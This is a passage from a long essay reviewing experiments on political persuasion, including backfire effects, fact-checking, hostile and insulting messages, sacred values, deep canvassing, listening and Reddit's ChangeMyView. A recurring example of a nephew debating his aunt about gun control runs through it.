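On the seven-point scale, opponents and proponents moved by similar amounts, as parallel updating requires. In dollars, proponents moved more than twice as far as opponents, though some of the videos mentioned specific wages, which may have influenced the amounts people typed in. The direction was the same on both measures, and no group moved away from the arguments on average.

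Across these two experiments and the one on the death penalty, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. The exception was among supporters of gun control who saw evidence against it. Their score on the combined policy measure was 0.04 points higher than it would have been without that evidence, with a standard error of 0.06, so this may not have been a real backfire.

The changes are usually small. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) reports an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations in 20 survey experiments, similar to the effect of news articles on climate sceptics' beliefs. None of the subgroups Coppock examined, whether defined by demographics or earlier attitudes, moved away from the information.

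Longer texts may have larger effects. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby tested five opinion articles, including Rand Paul's on the flat tax. The articles shifted attitudes by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. Attitudes barely changed on issues that an article did not discuss, which suggests that people were responding to the arguments and not just becoming more agreeable.

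In 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand showed about 4,500 American partisans messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position influenced attitudes, often more than the message did. But the message had about the same effect whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed with it.

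In a hypothetical example, an argument raises support for a policy from 50 to 54, and a leader's opposition lowers it from 50 to 42. People who encounter both end up at about 46. The argument raised their support, since they would have ended at 42 without it, but someone who saw only the drop from 50 to 46 would conclude that it had backfired.

### Accepting the fact and keeping the opinion

Correcting a belief often does little to change the attitude that seems to rest on it. Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood (2020) found that fact-checking Trump's claims about rising crime made people's beliefs about crime more accurate, whichever candidate they supported, but did not make them like Trump less. *Processing political misinformation* reports that correcting false statements from Trump's first campaign made his supporters believe them less but did not change how they planned to vote. Coppock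 and several colleagues (2023) found that fact-checks during the 2020 election improved accuracy but had "minuscule" effects on attitudes.

Voters who keep supporting a candidate after a false claim is corrected are not necessarily being stubborn. They may support the candidate because of taxes, abortion or judges, and one wrong claim about crime has no bearing on those reasons. Voters who assume all politicians exaggerate also learn little about a candidate from one exaggeration. To show that voters are ignoring something they ought to care about, a researcher would need to know how much honesty matters to them compared with everything else.

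Some people seem to look for a way to keep their opinion. In four experiments published in 2019, the Danish political scientist Martin Bisgaard gave people in several countries new facts about the economy. Supporters of the government and of the opposition both updated their beliefs about how the economy was doing. Their disagreement then moved to who was responsible, a question that is much harder to settle, and each side gave the government credit or blame as suited its politics.

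Bisgaard regards this as motivated reasoning, though prior beliefs could produce some of it. Someone with good reason to think a government is competent should suspect another cause when the economy does badly. Prior beliefs explain the pattern less well when people change their general view of how much governments control the economy each time the news changes.

Feelings may play a more direct role in what the political scientist Emily Thorson calls belief echoes. In Thorson's experiments, published in 2016, people read a damaging claim about a politician and then a correction. They accepted that the claim was false but still liked the politician less than people who had never seen the claim.

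Thorson gives two explanations. The claim may add a bad feeling to the running tally that Lodge and Taber describe, which the correction does not fully remove. Or people may reason that a politician who attracts one accusation has probably done something else wrong. Thorson's results suggest that the bad feeling lingers in members of both parties, while the suspicion is more common among people who already disliked the politician's side. If the nephew falsely accuses a campaigner his aunt admires and then apologises, she may believe the apology and still feel slightly cooler towards the campaigner.

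*Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020) describes a broader version of this problem, the continued influence effect, in which false information still shapes people's judgements even when they remember the retraction. The effect can occur in people with no strong prior attitudes, so it does not require a wish to believe the false claim.

### Why false beliefs last

In 2015, twelve years after the invasion of Iraq, about four in ten Americans (42%) and half of Republicans (51%) told pollsters that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction there. It is odd that such beliefs last so long if corrections work and rarely backfire. Nyhan argues that corrections reach few of the people who need them, that their effects soon fade, and that politicians keep repeating the false claim.

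The correction of a rumour that President Obama was born abroad, for example, wore off but did not backfire. In April 2011, Obama released his full birth certificate to disprove the rumour, and belief that he was born in the United States rose immediately. By 2012, it had returned to its earlier level, whereas a backfire would have left it lower than before.

Forgetting seems to explain much of this fading. When researchers test people's memory a month after a correction, those who have gone back to a false belief often misremember being told it was true. Few remember the correction but reject it. The aunt may accept her nephew's figures in December and repeat her old view in March because she has forgotten the conversation. In that case, reminding her would help more than finding a better argument.

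Nyhan also thinks that people learn what to believe from politicians and commentators on their own side. Americans who follow politics closely are more divided over climate change than other Americans, perhaps because they hear their party's views more often. When Trump finally accepted in 2016 that Obama was born in the United States, false beliefs about Obama's birthplace seem to have declined. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because other things also changed during the campaign.

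Nyhan therefore recommends putting pressure on the people who spread false claims. In one field experiment, state legislators received letters reminding them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Those legislators were less likely to make claims that fact-checkers or others publicly questioned. Nyhan also suggests finding messengers a group already trusts, such as an evangelical climate scientist for evangelical Christians. But the messenger may matter less than expected. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports that even openly partisan fact-checkers can correct false beliefs.

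### Reading for pay

Participants in these experiments read texts they might never have chosen to read. Most receive money or course credit, and researchers often exclude those who fail an attention check. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* describes a study of the 2024 Olympics that set out to recruit 1,500 people in three countries. After the researchers removed those who failed an attention check or missed one of the two surveys, 606 people remained for the analysis of backfire. People who read a survey attentively may also read corrections more attentively, so the results may overstate how well corrections work on everyone else.

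Participants may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Guess and Coppock acknowledge this risk among online workers, who take part in many studies and may look for the "right" answer. The wish to please is unlikely to explain effects that last a month, but it could inflate effects measured straight after reading. Others may exaggerate in favour of their party. When researchers pay for correct answers, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrinks, but only modestly on well-known disputes. This suggests that most people believe what they say.

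Researchers also choose the issues, and corrections only suit claims that evidence can refute. Wood and Porter's results on 52 issues are therefore weak evidence of whether the aunt would change her mind about the value of owning a gun. Most of the texts are short, and participants usually see them once, whereas the aunt has heard about gun control for decades from people she trusts.

These experiments show that people can move towards unwelcome evidence on subjects that usually provoke strong feelings, but few measured what participants felt while reading. Participants also read alone, so they did not have to admit to anyone that they had been wrong.

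## Experiments that add insult, hostility or offence to sacred values

Guess and Coppock suspect that evidence drives people apart when the two sides insult each other. These survey experiments did not test that idea, but other researchers have, either by making the arguments insulting or by stirring up hostility before people read them.

### Arguments against the issue people care about most

So few experiments may have found backfire because their wording was calm, or because researchers chose the issues. Someone who cares little about the minimum wage, for example, has no view to defend. Yamil Velez, who trained at Stony Brook under the influence of Lodge and Taber, recalls in the essay *The Fairest Test* wanting to give their theory the most generous test possible, which meant asking each participant what they cared about and then arguing against it. Nobody could write thousands of such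 arguments by hand, but OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could produce them during the survey.

Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, ran five experiments this way. Participants wrote a sentence about an issue that mattered deeply to them and their position on it. The model turned the sentence into a statement, and participants rated it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The model then wrote arguments about it. Abortion and health care came up often, but no issue accounted for more than a quarter of the answers.

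In the first experiment, 1,782 people read four one-sentence arguments for their position, four against it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts. For example, a supporter of universal health care might read that it would mean long waits for non-urgent treatment. Some participants were told to focus on whether each argument was true. Others were told not to worry about accuracy and to consider what each argument meant to them given their existing beliefs, which should have encouraged a directional motive.

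People disparaged about 25% of the arguments when all four opposed their view, compared with 9% when all four supported it. Yet their agreement with their own position differed by at most 0.03 points between the groups. The second experiment left a week between the first survey and the arguments, in case people had repeated their earlier answers to seem consistent. Among the 1,137 people with usable answers about their main issue, agreement again stayed the same. People told to be accurate became slightly less certain after reading opposing arguments, by 0.17 points on a nine-point scale, compared with people who read supporting ones.

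Both experiments compared people who read opposing arguments only with people who read supporting ones, so polarization could have gone unnoticed if both kinds of argument made people firmer in their views. Velez and Liu checked this in the second experiment by examining how each person's answers changed. People who read opposing arguments became more moderate, and those who read only supporting arguments did not become firmer.

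For the third experiment, Velez and Liu recruited 2,000 people from another online platform. Some read a placebo text, and others read a "passionate rebuttal" of their own position, a strongly worded but civil paragraph. The rebuttal lowered agreement with that position by 0.51 points, or 0.26 standard deviations, though it did not make people less certain. It had a larger effect on people who knew a lot about politics, whom Lodge and Taber would expect to resist most.

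These figures imply a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with 0.78 in the second experiment. People who have just named a view they care deeply about should nearly all agree with it, so such a wide spread suggests that some answered carelessly or that the model misstated their view. The comparison with the placebo group is still fair, but the half-point drop may not apply to people with firm convictions.

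### Measures with room to rise

The seven-point rating could hardly have detected polarization, because participants in the second experiment already agreed with their own position at an average of 6.76 before they read anything. This ceiling effect can also make people look more persuadable than they are. Suppose 100 people start at 7, and an argument makes 50 of them firmer by one point and 50 less firm by one point. Their real average has not changed, but the scale cannot record the increases, so it shows an average drop of half a point. A certainty scale from 0 to 100 did not solve the problem, because 71% of participants in the first experiment chose 100.

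Velez and Liu tested new measures on 338 people and kept two. Attitude extremity is how much people say they would sacrifice to support their position. Attitude defence is how willing they say they are to defend it in situations such as a public interview or a campus speech. Fewer than 1% of people got the maximum score for extremity, compared with about 13% for defence.

The fourth experiment, with 2,017 people, used these measures and a much harsher style of argument. Velez and Liu told the model to write an emotionally charged paragraph that attacked what the person had said. A supporter of free public college read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". The fifth experiment, with 1,922 people, repeated the attack and added a civil counterargument for comparison. The table gives the effect of each message compared with a placebo text, in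 scale points:

| Message | Attitude extremity | Attitude defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (fourth experiment) | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Attack (fifth experiment) | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Civil counterargument (fifth experiment) | +0.09 | −0.22 |

The attack raised extremity in both experiments but raised defence in only one. Velez and Liu conclude that vitriolic arguments polarize people and civil ones do not. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of argument is weaker than the evidence that attacks have some effect. In the fifth experiment, the attack raised extremity by 0.11 points more than the civil argument did, but the standard error was roughly 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance. The two messages differed more clearly on defence, but only because the civil argument made people less willing to defend their position.

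These measures may also not show that people came to favour their position more strongly. Someone who has just read an insulting paragraph may be more willing to argue in public without liking free college any better than before. Velez and Liu reasonably treat a willingness to make sacrifices as a sign of a strong attitude. But they did not use the seven-point rating as an outcome in the last two experiments, so it is unclear whether an attack would have raised the rating that a civil rebuttal lowered.

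### Provoking hostility towards the other party

In Velez and Liu's experiments, the harsh and civil arguments could differ in content as well as tone. Kim, in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, kept the evidence the same and varied how hostile people felt when they read it. Kim's two experiments had 6,020 American participants in total. Every message was about whether the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law also known as Obamacare, was slowing or speeding up the growth of health costs. Democrats and Republicans agreed that costs were important, so different values were less likely to explain different reactions.

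The first experiment involved no provocation. In 2016, 1,514 people read a placebo text or one of four messages giving strong or weak evidence for or against the law. The strong evidence showed clear differences in national data, while the weak evidence showed smaller differences, came from a single area or had little to do with the question.

Unwelcome messages moved both Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs about costs, and their attitudes to the law, towards the evidence. Strong evidence moved them further. People were no more biased when the evidence was weak and easy to dismiss, as they should have been if they resist by finding excuses. On average, the messages narrowed the gap between the parties' attitudes by about 4 points out of 100.

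Kim also tested whether people forget unwelcome facts sooner. In the first experiment, a four-wave panel, Kim surveyed the same people up to four times: before the messages, straight after them, and about 80 and 160 days later. Most of the effects had faded by the third survey, but the effects of unwelcome messages had not faded faster than those of welcome ones. People also remembered welcome and unwelcome statistics about equally well. Only 850 people answered the last survey, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. A separate experiment about the economy, with a follow-up after ten days, gave similar results.

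The second experiment, in August 2018, had 4,506 participants. Some partisans first wrote about why they preferred their own party and disliked the other one, while the rest wrote about what dissatisfied them in their own party. Participants then read a placebo text or a message for or against the law, and the message was either civil or insulting. One insulting message called Republicans in Washington "idiotic". Kim treats people who criticised their own party and then read a civil message as the calm baseline, and counts the other three combinations of writing task and message tone as hostile.

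In the calm condition, welcome messages moved attitudes by 4 points out of 100 and unwelcome ones by 6. In the hostile conditions, welcome messages moved them by 7 points and unwelcome ones by 3. Suppose Democrats start at 70 and Republicans at 30, and both read evidence in favour of the law. In the calm condition, they end at 74 and 36, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 38. In the hostile conditions, they end at 77 and 33, so the gap grows to 44.

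Hostility therefore pushed the parties apart but did not cause backfire on average, because both sides still moved towards the evidence. This fits Little's suggestion that motivated reasoning weakens the effect of information more often than it reverses it. In one hostile condition, however, unwelcome evidence had no effect. Republicans who had written about what they disliked in the Democrats did not move after reading a civil message in favour of the law, whereas those who had criticised their own party moved by 6 points.

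Kim also simulated how unbiased Bayesians would respond to unwelcome information. People in the calm condition updated much as the simulation predicted, but people in the hostile conditions did not. This comparison depends on how much trust the simulation assigns to the message.

### What else the provocation may have changed

Kim's experiment randomly assigned Democrats to write about either the other party's faults or their own party's, so the two groups began with the same values and knowledge of health care, on average. If one group then responds less to the same unwelcome facts, something that happened during the experiment must explain the difference. This makes Kim's result stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than a comparison of Democrats with Republicans would be.

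Something other than hostility could still explain the result. People in the calm condition had just criticised their own party, which may have made them unusually open to the other side. Kim did not include a group with no writing task, to keep the other groups large. Participants in the first experiment had no writing task and also updated without moving further apart, so the calm condition may be close to normal, but the president changed between the two experiments.

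Writing about the other party's faults may also have brought specific objections to mind. A Republican who has just complained about wasteful spending can spot a weak point in a message about health costs without wanting to find one. Kim confirmed that the task changed feelings, as it widened the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 6 or 7 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. But those ratings measure how warmly people feel towards a party, and someone can dislike a party without being angry.

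The insults may have changed how much readers trusted the writer, who could be a campaigner, just as the institute in the gun dispute could be a lobby group. If insults lower a reader's trust from 50% to 20%, a message that would have doubled the reader's odds that a claim is true multiplies them by only 1.25, whether or not the reader is angry.

People also resisted civil messages after the hostile writing task. Distrust of an insulting writer cannot explain this unless thinking about the other party's faults made people suspicious of anyone who seemed to be on its side.

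### Offers that offend without an insult

A polite proposal can also cause outrage. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods. Sacred values need not be religious, and can include racial equality and individual liberty. A taboo trade-off weighs a sacred value against an ordinary one, for instance by setting a price on a baby or a vote.

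In two experiments, people responded to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage and moral cleansing. Outrage means harshly judging the person who considers the trade-off, feeling anger and contempt, and wanting to punish them. Cleansing means doing something to reaffirm the threatened value. Tetlock and colleagues argue that merely thinking about a taboo trade-off can make people feel tainted, because a parent who works out what price to accept for a child has already failed as a parent.

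Using evidence can also break a taboo. Tetlock and colleagues use the term "forbidden base rates" for statistics that a Bayesian would use without hesitation but that offend a moral community, such as differences in crime rates between racial groups. People committed to racial equality were the least likely to use such statistics when judging individuals, and the angriest at those who did. Someone who refuses to use a statistic on moral grounds may still believe it is accurate. If the nephew calculates that a gun law costs ten million dollars for each life it saves, his aunt may object to the calculation itself without disputing the number.

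Sacred values are often less absolute than people say. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another. The nephew might do better to argue that the same ten million dollars would save five children in a hospital, so that his aunt compares lives with lives.

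*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested these ideas among people in a real conflict, surveying 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. According to *Reframing Sacred Values*, researchers had more often relied on American college students who volunteered.

All participants opposed the compromises, but some, whom Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, ruled them out whatever the benefit to their people. Moral absolutists made up 46% of settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on refugees' right to return and on Jerusalem, and about four fifths of refugees on the right to return.

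Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic deal asked settlers to accept that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. A second version added a material benefit, a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The third instead added a symbolic concession: Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. The basic deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so this concession was meant to bring no further practical gain.

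Material benefits made non-absolutists less opposed to the deal, as one would expect from people weighing costs against benefits, but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Symbolic concessions reduced absolutists' anger or disgust in all three groups. Among Palestinian students, they roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust, so if 30% had reacted that way to the basic deal, about 18% would do so after the concession. The evidence that symbolic concessions reduced support for violence was clear among refugees but borderline among settlers.

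Symbolic concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that a deal would succeed, which counts against the practical explanation that such concessions reassure people that the other side is serious about peace. Perhaps people see an apology or a matching sacrifice as a sign of respect, and a payment as a sign that the other side thinks their convictions are for sale. In a 2006 interview, Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, wanted an Israeli apology for 1948 before any negotiation over the right of return.

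*What Sustains Wars* extends this result to real programmes and warns that trying to buy off committed extremists could backfire. The experiments do not support a claim this broad, because no participant received or turned down any money. The results also do not show that absolutists would reject evidence about a question of fact, because Ginges and colleagues studied reactions to offers.

### Threat and blame in Dutch videos

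Political messages often blame a group without insulting the viewer. In 2017, van der Plas, Todorova and colleagues showed 1,825 Dutch adults one short video each about immigration, climate change or health care (*Threat and blame frames in political rhetoric about societal issues*, 2026). The images stayed much the same, but the narration was neutral, emphasised a threat, or blamed someone for the problem. Both hostile versions made viewers angrier than the neutral one, with blame having the larger effect, but neither made them detectably more afraid.

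Viewers who felt worse were more willing to share a video, but blame itself made people less willing to share. Van der Plas and colleagues also report that threat and blame increased agreement with the videos, so angering viewers did not make them reject the message. One reason may be that viewers were angry at the people in the story and not at the narrator, although the researchers also suggest that the video itself may have annoyed some viewers.

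In a second study, 27 people watched all the videos in a brain scanner. Patterns of activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in following stories, differed more from person to person during threat and blame videos than during neutral ones. The researchers call this neural polarization, but people's brains can respond differently to a video without their opinions becoming more divided.

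The neutral and hostile videos also made different claims. One neutral video said that immigrants sometimes get financial support to survive, while a hostile version said that they take advantage of taxpayers' money. A viewer could calmly accept the first claim and reject the second. The study therefore shows that hostile political language makes people angry, but not how it affects their response to the same evidence.

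### Anger, disrespect, distrust or loyalty

The experiments on insults and party hostility consistently show that a hostile setting can make people less receptive, but they do not establish that anger is the reason. Velez and Liu suggest that people are answering aggression with aggression, but they did not test this explanation.

Perceived disrespect explains why a polite offer of money can offend and an apology can help. It could also explain the reaction to Velez and Liu's attacks. PsyPost describes experiments in which demagogic speeches made people on either side feel that their core values were under attack. But disrespect does not easily explain the Republicans in Kim's experiment who stopped responding to a civil message. Nobody had insulted them, and they had made themselves hostile by writing about the Democrats.

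Distrust could explain why unwelcome evidence is less persuasive, but someone who merely ignores an untrustworthy writer should keep the same view. Velez and Liu's participants who read an attack became more committed than those who read a placebo. Distrust could produce that result only if they learned something from the attack, for example that their opponents are unreasonable and therefore probably wrong.

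People may also have wanted to show loyalty. They can say in a survey that they would make sacrifices for a cause without making any, so they can easily exaggerate how extreme their attitudes are. A real donation would be a better test. Loyalty is a less convincing explanation of Kim's results, because the hostile writing task had no detectable effect on attitudes to the health care law among people who then read only the placebo text. People who simply wanted to support their side could have done so without reading any evidence.

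An experiment could separate some of these explanations by having one person deliver the insult and another present the evidence. If a cousin calls the aunt a fool and her nephew then calmly shows her the homicide figures, she may still be angry, but she has no new reason to distrust her nephew. If she discounts the figures anyway, distrust of an insulting source cannot explain why.

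## Conversations between people

Unlike someone reading an argument alone, a person in a conversation can question it and point out what it leaves out, and the person trying to persuade them can respond to their actual reasons. Persuasion can still fail. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own and concluded that campaign contact and advertising probably have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Some conversations about a single policy or group of people have been more persuasive.

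### Deep canvassing

Conventional canvassers mostly read from a script. In the Immigration Strategic Messaging Project's *Deep Canvass Deep Change* (2019), campaigners define deep canvassing as a conversation in which canvasser and voter both tell personal stories. Suppose a canvasser knocks on the nephew's door to discuss legal status for unauthorised immigrants. The conversation takes about ten minutes and has four main steps:

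1. The canvasser asks what he thinks and why, and does not criticise the answer.
2. The canvasser asks about a time when someone showed him compassion when he really needed it. He might describe a neighbour who took him in after a fire.
3. The canvasser tells a story about an immigrant they know, or about themselves if they are an immigrant.
4. The canvasser encourages him to say what the stories imply, corrects common misconceptions, explains their own view, and asks whether his has changed.

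Campaigners at the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed the method after California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008, according to Scientific American. In 2014, Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in the journal Science that it had unusually large effects on support for same-sex marriage. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla discovered problems with the data when they tried to repeat the study. Science retracted the article within months, after LaCour admitted falsifying some details, including how he collected the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016).

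In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) then tested the method themselves in Miami, where the county had just passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination and campaigners feared a backlash. The researchers recruited 1,825 voters by post for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys. They randomly assigned half to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling, and 501 people across the two groups came to the door. Visiting both groups matters because people who open the door to a stranger may be more tolerant than people who don't.

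People who had talked with a canvasser about transgender people were more accepting of them three days to three months later. Their feelings were about 10 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Both Democrats and Republicans became more accepting, and canvassers were effective whether or not they were transgender.

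The evidence on policy is weaker. In the first two surveys, the conversation made no difference to support for the law. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition from the third survey onwards. Support was then 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who had taken part in the conversation. After everyone watched an advertisement attacking such laws, the gap was 0.40 points, and at three months it was 0.30. The last two gaps were statistically significant only under a lenient, one-sided test.

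### Which part of the conversation works

The Miami conversations included a definition, a video, arguments and stories, so the experiment could not show which of these mattered. Kalla and Broockman (2019) tested whether the stories mattered in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. In autumn 2018, canvassers reached 2,374 people at their doors in Tennessee and California. One group had the full conversation about unauthorised immigrants. A second had the same conversation without stories, with only corrections and arguments. A third talked briefly about something else.

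The full conversation reduced prejudice and increased support for policies that help immigrants. The combined effect was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, and it lasted around four and a half months. The share of these policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. These figures include people who ended the conversation almost immediately, so the effect on those who took part was larger, about 0.12 standard deviations.

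Arguments without stories had no detectable effect, and the difference between the two versions was statistically significant. Arguments may still be useful in conversation, because the result doesn't rule out an effect of up to about 0.07 standard deviations. The average effect in Coppock's survey experiments was 0.21, which would shrink to between 0.07 and 0.10 if a third to a half of it remained after ten days. The canvassers' arguments may therefore have worked nearly as well as written ones without the surveys detecting it.

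The full conversation also lasted 11 minutes on average, compared with 5 without the stories. Length alone probably does not explain the difference, because a longer conversation was no more effective in a second experiment, about transgender people. In that experiment, some canvassers exchanged stories with voters and showed them a video in which a transgender woman describes a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilet. Others only showed and discussed the video. Both versions had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, although the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between them. In a third experiment, phone conversations had an effect of 0.04.

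The nephew may therefore not need to tell a story of his own. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) tested three ways of using stories: recalling a similar experience of one's own, describing what happened to a member of the group whom one knows, and hearing about a member's experience. The results supported the third, which the researchers call perspective-getting.

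Kalla and Broockman suggest that stories work because people resist arguments to protect their self-image. Accepting an argument means admitting a mistake, whereas hearing a story does not seem to require anything of the listener, and a story is harder to rebut. But larger studies of self-affirmation give little support to the idea that self-image is the main obstacle. A story may simply give new information to someone who has never met an unauthorised immigrant. It may also arouse sympathy, in which case emotion helps change the listener's mind.

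Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) concluded from eight experiments that the storyteller does not need to resemble the listener (*Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*).

### Listening and receptive language

Good listening has three parts, according to *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*. Listeners pay attention, which they show by nodding or making eye contact. They show that they understand, for instance by asking open questions or summarising what the speaker said. They also show that they mean well and are not judging.

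In *Can high quality listening predict lower speakers' prejudiced attitudes?*, Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2020) studied people talking about their own prejudices. Speakers with an attentive, non-judgemental listener reported less prejudice than those with a poor listener. Itzchakov and colleagues think good listening helps speakers understand their own attitudes and makes them more open to change. However, the listeners in these conversations were not trying to win an argument.

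*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good listening makes a speaker more persuasive. Trained canvassers had ten-minute video conversations with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly assigned whether each canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether they practised good listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed attitudes to policy for at least five weeks. Good listening made people think more about the subject and see the canvasser more favourably, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

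*Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (BFHU, 2025) also found that good listening made people less defensive. If defensiveness had kept them from accepting the story, reducing it should have made the story more persuasive, but it did not. Defensiveness may have fallen too little to matter, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will accept a good case once they stop feeling threatened.

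The experiment does not show that listening is pointless, because its participants had already agreed to a conversation, whereas a relative who feels ignored can end one. The result is also consistent with the evidence that vitriol can harden attitudes, since a canvasser who listens poorly is not insulting anyone.

In 2020, Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues studied a related skill they call conversational receptiveness, which means using words that show a willingness to engage with an opposing view. Examples include acknowledging what the other person said, mentioning points of agreement and avoiding absolute claims. Instead of "You're wrong, gun laws don't work", the nephew could say, "I understand why you worry about school shootings, and I worry about them too. These figures suggest that this law may not have reduced homicides."

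Writers who followed such advice seemed like better partners for future work, and readers rated their messages as more persuasive, though these ratings don't show whether readers changed their minds. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* reports that one person's receptive language leads the other to use it too, and improves how they see each other and each other's side.

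Other choices can make disagreements go better without necessarily changing anyone's view. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* deliberately examines respect rather than persuasion. If the nephew says he once needed a gun to scare off a burglar, his aunt may respect him more and still support the same laws.

Talking rather than typing may also help. *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* includes an experiment at political events on three American campuses, in which researchers randomly assigned students to speak or type to each other. Everyone sat opposite their partner with a laptop, which reduced other differences between the two groups, but typing to someone across a table is an unusual way to argue.

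### Appealing to the other side's values

People usually defend a policy with the values that led them to support it. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed using the listener's values instead, a technique called moral reframing. In experiments published in 2015, conservatives supported universal health care more after reading that it would leave fewer Americans sick and infected, an appeal to purity. Liberals supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help disadvantaged people get ahead, an appeal to fairness.

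Later experiments applied the idea to political candidates. In 2018, Jan Voelkel and Feinberg reported that conservatives supported Donald Trump less after reading a message accusing him of disloyalty than after one accusing him of unfairness. Liberals responded more to a message accusing Hillary Clinton of unfairness than to one accusing her of disloyalty.

*An authoritarianism-compatible text changes British attitudes towards EU immigration* describes an experiment with 3,067 people in Britain in March 2023. Two texts gave the same facts about a fictitious Polish immigrant called Sonia and about immigrants' contribution to taxes and the health service, but one was meant to suit moderately authoritarian readers and the other to suit readers low in authoritarianism. A third text was about bread. As the paper's title indicates, the text for authoritarian readers changed attitudes. The test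 of moral reframing is the comparison between the two texts about Sonia, because comparing either one with the bread text shows only whether reading about her has any effect.

Moral reframing is better suited to changing attitudes than factual beliefs. The nephew could appeal to his aunt's concern for safety by talking about a woman who lives alone, an hour from the nearest police station. That might make her less keen on a strict law, but it gives her no reason to change her mind about whether such laws reduce homicides.

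### People who ask for opposing arguments

Researchers can use ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, to observe people who want to hear opposing views. Posters explain an opinion in at least 500 characters and accept that it may be flawed. Others then argue against it, and moderators enforce rules meant to keep the discussion in good faith. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta" and explains what changed. The forum opened in January 2013 and had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023).

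Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 20,000 discussions from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum in *Winning Arguments*. Posters on the forum award a "delta" to replies that change their view. In discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster, about 30% of posters awarded a delta. Some of these posters may have changed their minds only on a minor point, and some who awarded nothing may have been slightly persuaded.

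People who replied early were more likely to succeed. In discussions with ten or more challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Replying early also helped people using the forum for the first time, so the pattern wasn't just due to experienced debaters getting there first. Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster were more likely to succeed, but after five rounds they had almost no chance. This may be because the posters still arguing by then were the hardest to persuade.

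Tan and colleagues studied wording by pairing each successful argument with a similar unsuccessful one in the same discussion. Successful arguments tended to be longer, contain more links and use calmer words. The best predictor of success was using different words from the original post, perhaps because those arguments raised points the poster had not considered. Still, predictions based on wording shared with the post identified the successful argument in only 65% of pairs, compared with about 60% for length alone and 50% for guessing.

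Predicting which posters would change their minds was even harder. Human judges who compared two posts did no better than chance, and a computer model scored 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Posters who changed their minds had tended to write more calmly and to say "I" rather than "we", but the differences were slight. The nephew therefore has little reason to conclude from his aunt's tone that she cannot be persuaded.

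Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these features causes people to change their minds. Calm writers, for instance, may also know more about the subject. ChangeMyView users differ from most people in an argument because they have chosen an opinion they are prepared to doubt and asked strangers to challenge it. The aunt did neither, and she may find it harder to concede to her nephew, whom she has to face afterwards, than to someone she will never meet.

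### Expecting the other side to be closed-minded

Many people avoid charged conversations because they think their opponents won't listen. Petrova (2026), in *Voters vastly underestimate the open-mindedness of their political rivals*, reports on research led by André Mata at the University of Lisbon. The researchers began by surveying 198 people in Portugal and 402 in Sweden about their own willingness to listen to contrary opinions. Political opponents were much more open-minded than people assumed, and learning this made people more willing to talk to them.

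People may rate themselves as more open than they are, since few like to call themselves closed-minded. But Tohidi and colleagues found a similar misjudgement when they measured climate sceptics' actual responses to news articles.

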